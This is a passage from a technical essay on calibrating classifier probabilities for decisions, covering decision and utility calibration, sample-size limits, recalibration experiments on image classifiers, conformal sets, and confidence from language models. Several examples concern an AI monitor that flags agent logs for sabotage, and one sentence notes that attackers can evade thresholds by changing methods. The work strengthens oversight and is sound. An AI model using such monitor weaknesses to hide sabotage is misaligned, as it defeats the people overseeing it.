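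If answer 1 means a security flaw, the first two rows both give it a 10% chance. At the costs above, a 10% chance of a 50-unit loss justifies a 3-unit review. Half of those reviews are wasted because the second row never contains a flaw, and the company could not tell which half from the stated lists.

A more dangerous failure needs four answers. With three, class-wise calibration also covers groups of answers, because the probability of "bug or flaw" is one minus the probability of "safe". With four, the sum of two calibrated probabilities can be badly wrong, as in the cat-or-dog case that Gopalan and colleagues describe. Three equally common lists are enough to produce such a failure:

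| Stated: safe, minor bug, backdoor, leaked password | Actual: safe, minor bug, backdoor, leaked password |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 |

Here "safe" is right 80% of the time, so the model passes the top-label check. Changes with a stated 10% chance of a backdoor contain one 10% of the time, and the same goes for leaked passwords and minor bugs, so it passes the class-wise check as well. Suppose the security team adds the probabilities for backdoors and leaked passwords to get the total risk. The first list has a total of 20%, but its changes never contain either problem. The other two each have a total of 10%, but 20% of their changes contain one of the problems. If the team has time to review only the third of the changes with the highest totals, it will review only changes that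 contain neither problem.

### Calibration for a stated family of decisions

Full calibration would prevent all these failures, but it demands far more than most users need. The code-review company has only two actions and doesn't care about differences between lists that lead to the same action. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this observation into a definition. They start from a user with a *loss function*, ℓ(y, a), which gives the cost of taking action a when the true answer is y. In the example, ℓ(flaw, accept) is 50 and ℓ(flaw, review) is 3. The user takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the stated list. *Decision calibration* requires that the loss the user expects equal the loss the user suffers, on average over all cases:

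E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))]

Here δ(p) is the action chosen for the list p, Ŷ is an imaginary answer drawn from that list, and Y is the true answer. The user can calculate the left side without knowing any outcomes. With the list 0.90, 0.09, 0.01, the company accepts the change and expects to lose 0.68. It loses that amount in case A but 4.52 in case B, so decision calibration fails in case B.

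The definition requires the equation to hold for every loss function in a family, combined with every decision rule that is best for some loss in that family. The user therefore knows in advance how much loss the decisions will incur, which matters when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital loses track of its patients. The user also has no reason to switch to a rule designed for another loss in the family. By construction, the user's own rule has the lowest expected loss according to the stated lists, and because expected loss equals actual loss for both rules, it has the lowest actual loss too.

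Zhao and colleagues then ask which families of losses correspond to the older definitions. Their Theorem 1 gives three answers:

| Definition | Decisions it supports |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Answer or say "I don't know", when every wrong answer costs the same |
| Class-wise calibration | Say that one particular answer is true, say that it is false, or decline, with separate costs for false alarms and misses |
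| Full calibration | Any decision whose cost depends only on the action and the true answer |

In the family for confidence calibration, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a loss of β, which is between 0 and 1. Answering with confidence h has an expected loss of 1 − h, so the user answers when h is above 1 − β. Only answered cases contribute to the difference between actual and expected loss, which equals the total gap between confidence and accuracy among them, divided by the number of all cases. If confidence calibration holds, this difference is zero at every threshold. Conversely, if it is zero at every threshold, it is also zero for the cases between any two thresholds, however close, so confidence must match accuracy at each level.

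In this sense, confidence calibration is exactly what a user needs to choose between an answer and "I don't know". The equivalence covers all values of β together, so a company that will always use the same threshold needs only that average confidence match average accuracy among the answers above that threshold.

Theorem 1 compares the doctor's rule only with other rules in the family, which all put a threshold on the confidence and ignore the diagnosis, so a rule that also uses the diagnosis can do better. Suppose a doctor sees the two types of patient and saying "I don't know" has a loss of 0.5. The confidence of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the doctor always gives the diagnosis. The expected and actual losses are both 0.4, as Theorem 1 guarantees. But a doctor who gave the diagnosis only for disease 2 and said "I don't know" for disease 1 would lose 0 on half the patients and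 0.5 on the other half, or 0.25 on average. Top-label calibration would have given the doctor the right confidence for each disease.

The proof for full calibration uses a user who takes a different action for every list, so errors in different lists can't cancel. Real users rarely have that many options. A hospital may receive probabilities for seven skin conditions but choose only whether to treat. Zhao and colleagues therefore study all losses with a limited number of actions, K. They prove that a forecaster who satisfies decision calibration for this family is as good as a fully calibrated one for any one user. The user can replace each list with the average of all the lists that lead to the same action. At most K lists remain, they are fully calibrated, and every decision stays the same.

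Gopalan and colleagues show that searching that family for the worst violation is still as hard as a learning problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. But a company that knows its own costs can skip the search and check one loss.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, use a slightly stricter version of decision calibration. For each action, the average stated list must match the actual frequencies among the cases that trigger the action. The example with two types of patient would fail this test because the doctor's two diagnoses are separate actions. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if a forecaster passes the test, no policy based on the forecasts has a better worst-case result than acting on the stated list. Other policies might do better in some possible worlds, but the user doesn't know which world is real.

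Even then, an action can have the expected average cost and still be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose that in case A all ten security flaws are among 100 changes that share a slightly different list from the rest, say with 0.901 for safe. The company accepts all 1,000 changes at the average cost it expected, 0.68. But accepting those 100 costs at least 5 units each on average, so it should have reviewed them. Full calibration would have exposed them because no other change has their list.

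### The range of losses that a calibrated answer allows

Top-label calibration doesn't determine the cost of accepting "safe, 0.90", but it does limit it. Take all cases in which a system reports the same answer with confidence h, and assume that a correct answer costs nothing. If top-label calibration holds, a share 1 − h of these cases are errors. Let m be the cost of the cheapest possible error and M the cost of the most expensive one. Each error costs at least m and at most M, so the expected loss per case satisfies

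(1 − h) × m ≤ expected loss ≤ (1 − h) × M

No narrower range is possible with top-label calibration alone, because the errors might all be of the kind with the smallest loss or all of the kind with the largest. In the code-review example, a confidence of 0.90 puts the expected loss between 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 50 = 5. Cases A and B, with losses of 0.68 and 4.52, are near the two ends. A review has a loss of 3, which is inside the range, so the confidence alone isn't enough to decide whether to review.

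If the confidence h is above 0.94, accepting the answer has a lower expected loss than reviewing it, whatever the alternatives are, because (1 − h) × 50 is then less than 3. At 0.95, for example, the expected loss from accepting is at most 2.5 units, even if every error is a security flaw.

The bound is less useful in the other direction. To prove that a review is worthwhile whatever the alternatives are, (1 − h) × 2 would have to exceed 3, which is impossible because it is never more than 2. A minor bug costs less than a review, so if all the errors were minor bugs, the company should never pay for a review. If a review cost only 0.1 units, it would be justified at a confidence of 0.90, since the expected cost of accepting would be at least 0.2 units.

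In general, with a review cost of r, accepting is certainly right above a confidence of 1 − r/M, and reviewing is certainly right below 1 − r/m. Between the two, the right decision depends on the alternatives. When every error costs the same, m equals M and the two thresholds merge into the single threshold from Theorem 1, with β equal to r/M. The company would therefore use the cautious threshold of 0.94 if it treated every error as a security flaw.

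The threshold rises quickly with the cost of the worst error. If a missed flaw cost 300 units, the company would need a confidence of 0.99, and at 10,000 units it would need 0.9997. At that level, the guarantee relies on the model being wrong no more than three times in 10,000 reports. Small calibration errors also matter more as the worst-case cost grows. If the true accuracy may be up to 2 percentage points below the stated confidence, the upper limit becomes (1 − h + 0.02) × M, and the threshold in the original example rises from 0.94 to 0.96. With a worst-case cost of 300, even a stated confidence of 100% would not be enough, because the upper limit would still be 0.02 × 300 = 6 units and a review costs 3. A low ECE doesn't rule this out, because ECE is an average over all confidence levels and the gap may be larger at the level where the company acts.

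Using the upper limit whenever the alternatives are unknown applies the approach of Kiyani and colleagues, in which the user considers every set of true frequencies that fits the calibration guarantee and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. At a confidence of 0.90, the worst case is that all errors are security flaws, so the cautious company reviews. If it is in case A, this caution costs it 2.32 units per change.

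Caution does not always reduce the payoff so much. Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule for choosing among three staffing levels, using forecasts of daily bicycle hire that had a weak calibration guarantee of a different kind. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule earned an average payoff of 0.463, against 0.474 for simply trusting the forecasts. When the researchers changed the outcomes to hurt the trusting rule as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious rule earned 0.412 and the trusting rule 0.393. Caution reduces the payoff more in the code-review example because the losses from its different errors vary by a factor of 25.

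### When the cost depends only on the answer given

Top-label calibration gives the exact expected loss if the cost of an error depends on the reported answer and not on the true one. Let k(c) be the cost of wrongly reporting answer c. The expected loss of acting on the report is then (1 − h) × k(c), and the user knows both h and k(c).

The harm from a wrong alarm often depends little on what the log actually contained. If a monitor labels a harmless log "sabotage" and the company shuts down the agent, the interruption does about the same harm whether the log contained a configuration slip or nothing unusual. But a wrong "safe" verdict may have let through a typing error or a backdoor, so its harm depends on which one the monitor missed. The same system can therefore need only a top-label check for its alarms and a stricter check for its "safe" verdicts.

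Confidence calibration is not enough even when the loss from an error depends only on the answer given. Suppose that wrongly treating a patient for disease 1 causes a loss of 10, and wrongly treating one for disease 2 causes a loss of 1. Half the patients are treated for each disease, all with a confidence of 0.6, so the doctor expects an average loss of 0.4 × (10 + 1) / 2 = 2.2. But 80% of the patients treated for disease 1 don't have it, while everyone treated for disease 2 has it, so the actual average loss is 0.8 × 10 / 2 = 4. The doctor's estimate is too low because confidence calibration pools the two diagnoses, and all the errors are in the one with the larger loss.

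### If the user never sees the alternatives

One might object that there is little reason to check probabilities nobody receives. Many systems return one answer and one number, and they don't report probabilities for the alternatives, if they compute them at all. If a check should group cases by what the recipient was told, as Gupta and Ramdas argue, then top-label calibration is enough for a report of "safe, 0.90".

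The objection is right about what one can test in such a report, but the company bears the loss from a missed security flaw whether or not anyone told it the probability. The company receives the same 1,000 reports in cases A and B, and it cannot find out which case it is in by testing the reported number.

One remedy that needs no extra output from the model is to investigate a sample of wrong "safe" verdicts and estimate the average loss per error, which is 6.8 units in case A and 45.2 in case B. Multiplying this by 1 − h gives an expected loss of 0.68 in case A and 4.52 in case B. The estimate holds only while the mix of errors stays the same. If attackers start submitting more backdoors and the model misses them, the old average will be too low, even though the share of correct "safe" verdicts may hardly change.

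Another remedy is to ask the model for the probability of the event that matters, such as "this change contains a security flaw", and calibrate that number. The event either happens or doesn't, like rain in a weather forecast. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that, for a yes-or-no event, users can trust a calibrated probability as if it were the true one, whatever their loss function. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) similarly states that the best way to turn calibrated predictions into actions is to act as if they were correct.

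Among the changes with a stated flaw probability s, a share s contain a flaw. If only flaws matter, accepting costs 50 × s per change on average, so the company should review whenever s is above 3/50, or 6%. This comparison is correct for each value of s, so no other rule based on s alone can do better. Silva Filho and colleagues note that users of calibrated two-outcome scores can minimise their expected cost by choosing the right threshold. A company with different costs could use the same probabilities with its own threshold.

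Accounting for minor bugs changes the threshold only slightly. At a confidence of 0.90 in "safe", the expected loss from accepting is 50 × s for the flaws plus 2 × (0.1 − s) for the bugs, which exceeds 3 when s is above about 5.8%. The flaw rate is well below this threshold in case A (1%) and well above it in case B (9%), so knowing s settles whether to accept, which the confidence alone could not.

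The extra number also needs resolution, as rain forecasts do. Suppose the company receives the 2,000 changes from both cases mixed together, and the model gives each a 5% chance of a flaw. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 2,000 changes have a flaw. The company accepts them all and loses 2.6 units per change, which is less than it would lose by reviewing them all. A model that gave 1% for changes from case A and 9% for those from case B would also be calibrated, but the company would then accept the first group and review the second, losing an average of 1.84 units per change.

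### Choosing the event, and checking the cost itself

Asking about a specific event protects the company only against the dangers it thought to include. If the question is about security flaws, a change that silently deletes customer records may count as a minor bug, and even a perfectly calibrated answer would not measure the risk of that deletion.

If several dangers matter, the company should ask for their combined probability and calibrate that as a single event. Adding up separate probabilities can give a badly wrong result, as it did for backdoors and leaked passwords. In Vaicenavicius and colleagues' framework, an evaluator can divide the possible answers into groups, add the probabilities within each group, and test the result like any other classifier. Gopalan and colleagues go further and ask for a predictor whose probabilities are reliable for every possible group at once. The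 strict version is computationally hard, so they propose *projected smooth calibration*, which replaces sharp thresholds with gradual ones. It ensures that, for each group, the stated probabilities are close to those of some perfectly calibrated predictor. This is useful for a supplier whose customers worry about different dangers, but a company with one known concern doesn't need it.

Grouping also hides differences in loss within the group. If some security flaws cause a loss of 20 units and others 500, a calibrated probability of "security flaw" leaves the company with the same kind of range as before, though a narrower one. The company could name the worst flaws separately, but this becomes unwieldy when there are many levels of severity.

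Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, suggest checking expected payoffs directly, using what they call *utility calibration*. The evaluator calculates the payoff a user expects from each stated list and collects all cases where it falls in some interval. The evaluator then takes the gap between the average expected payoff and the average actual payoff, and multiplies it by the share of cases in the interval. The utility calibration error is the largest result over all possible intervals. The method covers payoffs that depend only on the true outcome, such as the severity of a disease or the loss from accepting a code change. It tests whether users can trust their payoff estimates, but doesn't guarantee that their decisions are the best possible.

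An evaluator has to judge the utility calibration error against the stakes of the decision. Hegazy and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, which for the code-review company means dividing all costs by 50. In case B, the company expects to lose 0.68 but loses 4.52, so the error is 3.84 / 50, or about 0.077. This is more than the cost of a review, which is 0.06 on the same scale. An evaluator who tolerated errors of up to 0.1 would approve a model that leads the company to the wrong decision on every change.

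An estimate of average payoff can be correct only because its errors cancel. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, study answers that form a tree, with broad categories that branch into narrower ones. They prove that the gap between expected and actual payoff is the sum of contributions from each branching point, and that positive and negative contributions can offset each other. They therefore measure each contribution before adding them up.

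In the code-review example, the tree first separates safe changes from defective ones, then separates defects into minor bugs and security flaws. Suppose the model again assigns these three outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but of 1,000 changes, 948 are safe, 40 have minor bugs and 12 have security flaws. The average loss from accepting a change is (40 × 2 + 12 × 50) / 1,000 = 0.68, exactly as predicted. The model overestimated the share of changes that are defective (10% instead of 5.2%) and underestimated the share of defects that are security flaws (10% instead of 23%). Measured in loss, these errors are −0.33 and +0.33 units per change, so they cancel.

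Here a top-label check would catch the problem, because "safe" is right 94.8% of the time, not 90%. With three answers, top-label calibration determines the share of safe changes, and a correct average cost then determines the split between bugs and flaws. With four answers, errors can cancel again. If backdoors and leaked passwords both cost 50 units, a model can overstate the probability of one, understate the other by the same amount, and still pass both checks. These errors don't affect the choice between accepting and reviewing a change, but they matter when a company must decide whether to search for a backdoor or change its passwords.

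## Experiments on image classifiers, and how much data the stricter tests need

Most examples in which the definitions of calibration disagree are artificial. The evidence on how far the definitions diverge in real systems comes from the years before language models dominated the field, when researchers studied calibration mainly on image classifiers. These are neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes and give a probability for every class.

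### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

Gupta and Ramdas tested the network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They sorted its answers on 10,000 test images into ten bins by confidence. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was almost the same, so the network looked well calibrated there when all classes were pooled. But in the same bin, only about 20% of its answers were correct when it chose one class, compared with about 90% when it chose another.

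These two percentages come from few images. About 92% of the test images had a confidence of 0.9 or more, which leaves about 800 for all the other bins and all ten classes. The top bin gives stronger evidence. Its overall gap was about 1 percentage point, but the gap was 5 points for one class that the network chose for about 800 images. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points in a group of that size.

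Across four networks, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the pooled ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated network would show a ratio of about three, because splitting a bin into ten equal groups makes the random gaps about √10, or 3.2, times as large. The absolute values are more informative. The four networks had a top-label ECE of 0.023 to 0.029, whereas by a rough calculation a perfectly calibrated network would get 0.01 to 0.015 on this test by chance, so some of the measured error was real.

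### Temperature scaling and histogram binning

The usual remedy for miscalibration is to adjust the probabilities after training, using labelled cases that played no part in it. The best-known method is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2017. A network computes a score z(l) for each class l and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

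p(l) = exp(z(l)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all classes j. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 when T is 1, and 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 when T is 2. One chooses the T that makes the true labels of the set-aside cases most probable. The order of the classes never changes, so the network gives the same answers as before with the same accuracy.

A single temperature T can't correct errors that go in opposite directions, because raising T lowers the confidence of every answer, including those about which the network was already underconfident. In the experiments by Gupta and Ramdas, temperature scaling reduced the top-label ECE for two of the CIFAR-10 networks and left it unchanged for the other two.

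*Histogram binning* can treat each answer separately. Their version works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the set-aside images and sort them by the class it chooses.
2. Within each class, order the images by confidence and cut them into bins of at least n images each.
3. Work out the share of correct answers in each bin.
4. For a new image, find the bin that fits its class and confidence, and report that bin's share of correct answers as the new confidence.

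They prove that the top-label ECE is then at most √(1/(2n)) on average, where n is the number of images per bin. This holds whatever the data look like, as long as new images come from the same population. They recommend between 50 images per bin, which gives a limit of 0.1, and 150, which gives 0.058. A guarantee of 0.01 would take 5,000 images per bin.

On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the top-label ECE to 0.018–0.021. The improvement was larger in the worst bin of any class, where the gap fell from 0.28–0.77 to about 0.1 or less. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method raised the ECE from 0.10–0.13 to 0.13–0.15. Gupta and Ramdas had 5,000 images for recalibration, or about 50 per class. With 15 bins, a typical bin held only three images. A variant that adjusts each class's probability using all 5,000 images and then rescales the probabilities had a much lower ECE, 0.07–0.09.

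Rare answers cause the same problem even in a large dataset. In another experiment, Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated a classifier of forest types on 40,671 cases, but it had chosen the rarest type only 183 times. At 100 cases per bin, 183 cases fill only one bin, so every report of this type gets the same confidence. A monitor that seldom reports "sabotage" would have the same problem.

### Recalibrating for a family of decisions

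Both methods focus on the chosen answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues set out to correct the whole list of probabilities, as far as users' decisions depend on it. They used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images covering seven conditions, and a network with around 90% accuracy. In one example, a hospital decides whether to treat a lesion, and the loss from leaving a malignant one untreated is far greater than the loss from treating a harmless one. When the hospital acted on the network's probabilities, its actual loss was generally much greater than it expected. After recalibration, the two losses almost matched.

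Their algorithm serves every user who has at most K actions to choose from:

1. Start with the network's lists of probabilities and a set of labelled cases.
2. Search for the decision rule that reveals the largest errors. A rule divides the lists into at most K groups, one per action, and the error in a group is the difference between its average list and the actual frequencies, weighted by the group's share of cases.
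3. Calculate that difference for each group, without the weighting.
4. Correct every list in the group by the difference, and adjust any result that is no longer a valid list of probabilities.
5. Repeat until no rule reveals a total error above a chosen tolerance ε.

In case B of the code-review example, every change has the same list (safe 0.90, bug 0.09, flaw 0.01), although 9% of the changes contain a flaw. All the lists fall into the "accept" group, and the algorithm moves 0.08 from "bug" to "flaw". The company then sees a 9% risk of a flaw and reviews the changes. Each round of corrections lowers the squared error of the lists, so the algorithm stops after on the order of K/ε² rounds.

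To test the method more broadly, Zhao and colleagues generated 500 random loss functions, drawing the loss for each action under each condition from a bell curve. They applied temperature scaling first, then recalibrated. With three actions, recalibration further reduced both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual loss, mostly within about five rounds. Accuracy also rose by 0.40 percentage points, since correcting the predicted probabilities can change which answer ranks highest.

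The team repeated the test on ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class collection, using 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The gap shrank again and accuracy rose by 0.30 points, but the benefit was smaller, and recalibration took more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. The test is also mild because random losses give a mix-up between two harmless conditions the same average weight as a missed cancer. The results therefore provide little evidence about cases where one rare error causes most of the harm.

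### The case for checking only the chosen answer

The best argument for checking calibration only on the chosen answer is that stricter forms of calibration are hard to verify. Suppose an evaluator rounds all probabilities to tenths and wants 100 cases for each distinct list of probabilities. With L possible answers, there are (L + 9)! / (10! × (L − 1)!) possible lists, because each one divides ten tenths among the answers. A top-label check with ten confidence bins per answer needs far fewer groups.

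| Possible answers | Distinct lists | Cases for full calibration | Cases for top-label calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 6,600 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 100,100 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 9,237,800 | 10,000 |

Rounding probabilities to tenths is also too coarse for dangerous alternatives, because a 1% and a 4% chance of sabotage both round to zero. Rounding to hundredths keeps them distinct, but even with only five answers, it allows about 4.6 million different lists of probabilities.

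*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) takes the argument furthest, calling stronger notions of calibration "both difficult and useless" for tasks that need only one confidence value, such as declining uncertain answers. It replaces the many classes with a single question, whether the prediction is correct. With 25,000 ImageNet images, calibrating each class separately leaves only 25 positive examples per class, while all 25,000 can be used for the single question.

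This argument is sound when all errors are equally serious, but when some are more serious than others, the alternatives are just as important even though they are difficult to check.

The table also overstates the problem for systems that use few lists. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the amount of data needed depends on how many different lists the predictor gives. A company could restrict its monitor to 20 standard lists, and if they were equally common, 2,000 cases would provide 100 for each. The company could then test full calibration directly, though the monitor would lose some resolution.

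### Limits on data and on computation

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, a cleverer test can't avoid the need for data. Two forecasters could use the same huge collection of probability lists, each list equally often. For the first, outcomes follow the stated probabilities. For the second, each list has one fixed outcome, drawn at random beforehand using the stated probabilities. If the outcome for the list 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 is a backdoor once, it is a backdoor every time. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but nobody can tell the two forecasters apart until some list comes up twice.

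If 92,378 lists are equally common, it takes about 380 cases on average to see any list twice, and one repeat is very little evidence. The number of clearly different lists grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, and so does the number of cases a test needs. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the number of cases still grows exponentially if the test only has to detect errors that vary smoothly from one list to the next.

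Decision calibration needs much less data. Zhao and colleagues show that, with K actions, L possible answers and N cases, the measured error is within roughly K^1.5 × L / √N of the true error, leaving out constants and logarithms. Keeping the same precision takes four times as many cases when the number of answers doubles, and eight times as many when the number of actions doubles. Large problems therefore still need a lot of data. With three actions, 1,000 classes and 40,000 images, the expression comes to about 26, although the error can never exceed 1.4. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement on ImageNet, which is an experimental result.

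Computation is a separate obstacle. The algorithm has to find, among infinitely many decision rules, the one that reveals the largest errors. The code-review company reviews a change when 50 times the flaw probability plus 2 times the bug probability exceeds 3. Like every rule that compares two expected losses, this one divides the space of possible lists with a flat boundary. Gopalan and colleagues compare the search to a hard learning problem, that of finding the flat boundary that best separates two kinds of points when some have the wrong label. The search is that hard even with only two actions. Zhao and colleagues search with blurred boundaries instead, which works in their experiments but may miss the worst rule.

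Projected smooth calibration covers every group of answers and has such blurring built in. Gopalan and colleagues give a provably correct test for it. With L possible answers and a tolerance of α, the data and running time grow like L raised to a power proportional to 1/α. If the power were exactly 1/α, ten answers and a tolerance of 0.1 would mean 10 billion steps. A user who cares only about groups of a few answers can replace L in this growth rate with the size of the largest group. They also prove, under standard assumptions, that no test for this notion can be efficient in both L and 1/α.

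Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, reduce the data requirement by giving rare lists less weight. In the most lenient version of their measure, the error for each list is the gap multiplied by the share of cases with that list, and only the largest such error counts. Recalibrating a predictor to within ε then takes about 1/ε² cases, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01, leaving out logarithmic factors, and the number of possible answers hardly affects this. At that tolerance, the method needs less data because it can ignore lists that cover less than 1% of the cases, since their error can't exceed 0.01 however wrong they are. In monitoring, the list that the monitor gives to every case of sabotage might be among those ignored.

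An evaluator may also want calibration to hold within many groups of cases, such as different languages or types of customer. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning a predictor with this property to within a tolerance ε takes about 1/ε³ cases when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At a tolerance of 0.05, that is 8,000 cases instead of 400, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is still enough.

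### Binning bias

Even for only the chosen answer, the ECE is a biased estimate of calibration error, because wide bins make it too low and small samples make it too high. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins, the ECE converges to a value at or below the true error as the amount of data grows.

In principle, the bias can be very large. Hegazy and colleagues cite a proof that, for any set of bins, some classifier has a true error at least 0.49 above the binned estimate. Suppose a classifier's confidences all lie close to 0.5, and its answers are always right at confidence 0.501, always wrong at 0.502, and so on in alternation. Each confidence is wrong by about 0.5, but any bin of ordinary width contains as many right answers as wrong ones and so looks perfectly calibrated.

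Because the bias differs between models, Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider it unjustified to compare two models by ECE alone. They recommend a test that draws an outcome for each case from the model's own probabilities, calculates the ECE, and repeats this many times. The simulated values show what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get. If the real ECE is higher than nearly all of them, the model is miscalibrated. Chance can easily produce an ECE of 0.05 on 200 cases, but it usually can't produce one of 0.02 on 20,000 cases.

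### Newer measures

Random error also affects incentives. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 1,000 such events, a forecaster who states every probability correctly has an expected ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins, and about 0.33 if each distinct probability has its own bin. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual events and says 50% every time gets a better score, about 0.01.

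A calibration measure is *truthful* if it rewards honesty as a proper scoring rule does. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) found that no known calibration measure had this property, and proposed one that does for yes-or-no events. Lu and colleagues extended it to many outcomes with a small change to the ECE. In each bin, they square the difference between the sum of the stated probabilities and the number of events that happened. They then add up the squares and divide by the square of the number of cases. The expected result has one part that depends on the reports and is zero when they are honest, and another that reflects chance and does not depend on the reports. This works for class-wise and full calibration.

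Squared error does not reward honesty if it is applied only to the confidence in the chosen answer, because the forecaster can change which answer that is. Suppose the true probabilities of three answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a single case is scored. An honest forecaster picks the likeliest answer with confidence 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.25. One who picks the least likely answer with a confidence just above one third has an expected squared error of about 0.18, and so does better by giving an answer that is probably wrong. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding to the squared error the share of wrong answers divided by the number of cases. The expected scores in the example then become 0.75 and 0.98, so the honest forecaster does better.

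They also compared versions of a small image network at different stages of training on CIFAR-100. When they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed under the usual ECE but stayed the same under the truthful measures.

The utility calibration of Hegazy and colleagues avoids fixed bins. For one stated payoff function, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases, not the number of possible answers. A company that knows its payoff function therefore needs no more data for 1,000 possible answers than for three.

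In their ImageNet experiments, the best recalibration method depended on the payoff. They recalibrated one network in several ways and tested each version on 1,500 random payoff functions of two kinds. *Vector scaling*, which extends temperature scaling with separate parameters for each class, was the best method when the payoff depended on how high the true answer ranked in the list, but the worst of the recalibration methods when the payoff depended on which answer was true, as it does when some errors are more dangerous than others.

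### Rare dangers

Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of its monitor's "safe" verdicts conceal sabotage. It checks n verdicts picked at random and finds no sabotage. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with the usual 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To support the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean verdicts. In general, finding no sabotage in n verdicts supports only the claim that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 verdicts. If the check finds one case, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4,700 verdicts to support the 0.1% claim.

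The arithmetic applies separately to each kind of report the company wants to rely on. In the code-review example, with a worst-case loss of 10,000 units, the company needed a confidence of 0.9997 to accept a change without review. To confirm that such reports are wrong no more than three times in 10,000, it would need about 10,000 of them in a row without an error.

Larger risks are much easier to measure. In the code-review example, 1% of the changes labelled "safe" contain a flaw in case A and 9% in case B. Engineers could examine 100 of these changes and conclude that they are in case B if they find at least five flaws. They would be wrong less than 1% of the time in case A and about 5% in case B. The company doesn't need millions of cases to choose between accepting and reviewing, because it is estimating only one rate and the two possible values are far apart.

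### Prediction sets

A system can also express uncertainty without stating probabilities. In *conformal prediction*, it returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common version starts with the probabilities that the model gave to the true answers in a collection of labelled cases. It sets a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for the number of cases. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability is at or above the threshold.

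With a threshold of 0.05, probabilities of 0.90 for safe, 0.01 for slip and 0.09 for sabotage give the set "safe or sabotage". Swapping the last two probabilities gives "safe or slip". The sets differ even though the confidence is 0.90 in both cases. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones.

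However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 1% of logs contain sabotage, the sets can leave out "sabotage" every time and still contain the true answer in 99% of cases. Gopalan and colleagues mention recent methods that extend the guarantee to important subpopulations. A set also doesn't show how likely each of its members is, so a company can't use it to calculate an expected loss.

Evaluators can set a separate threshold for sabotage using only logs known to contain it. If the threshold is the lowest probability of sabotage that the model gave to any of 19 such logs, a new sabotage log has at most a 1 in 20 chance of falling below it, because each of the 20 logs is equally likely to have the lowest value. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 examples, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. The guarantee holds only if new sabotage resembles the examples, and an attacker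 can prevent that by changing methods.

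## Experiments in asking language models for confidence

An image classifier computes a probability for every class when it classifies an image. A language model writes text, so an evaluator who wants a probability has to choose a way to get one. Several common methods produce a number only for the chosen answer.

### Six ways to get a number

A language model builds text out of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If a monitor must reply with one of three labels, the probabilities of those labels, rescaled to add up to one, form a full list like an image classifier's. Finding the probability of a longer answer is harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may write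 "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of one wording is not the probability of the answer. Wang and Zhang (2026) also note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many commercial providers don't disclose token probabilities.

An evaluator can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Researchers call this probability *P(True)*. The method treats the answer as either true or false, so the remaining probability covers all the alternative answers together and doesn't show how likely each one is.

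The easiest method, called *verbalized confidence*, is to have the model write a percentage next to its answer. This works with any model, but the model gives no percentage for the other possible answers.

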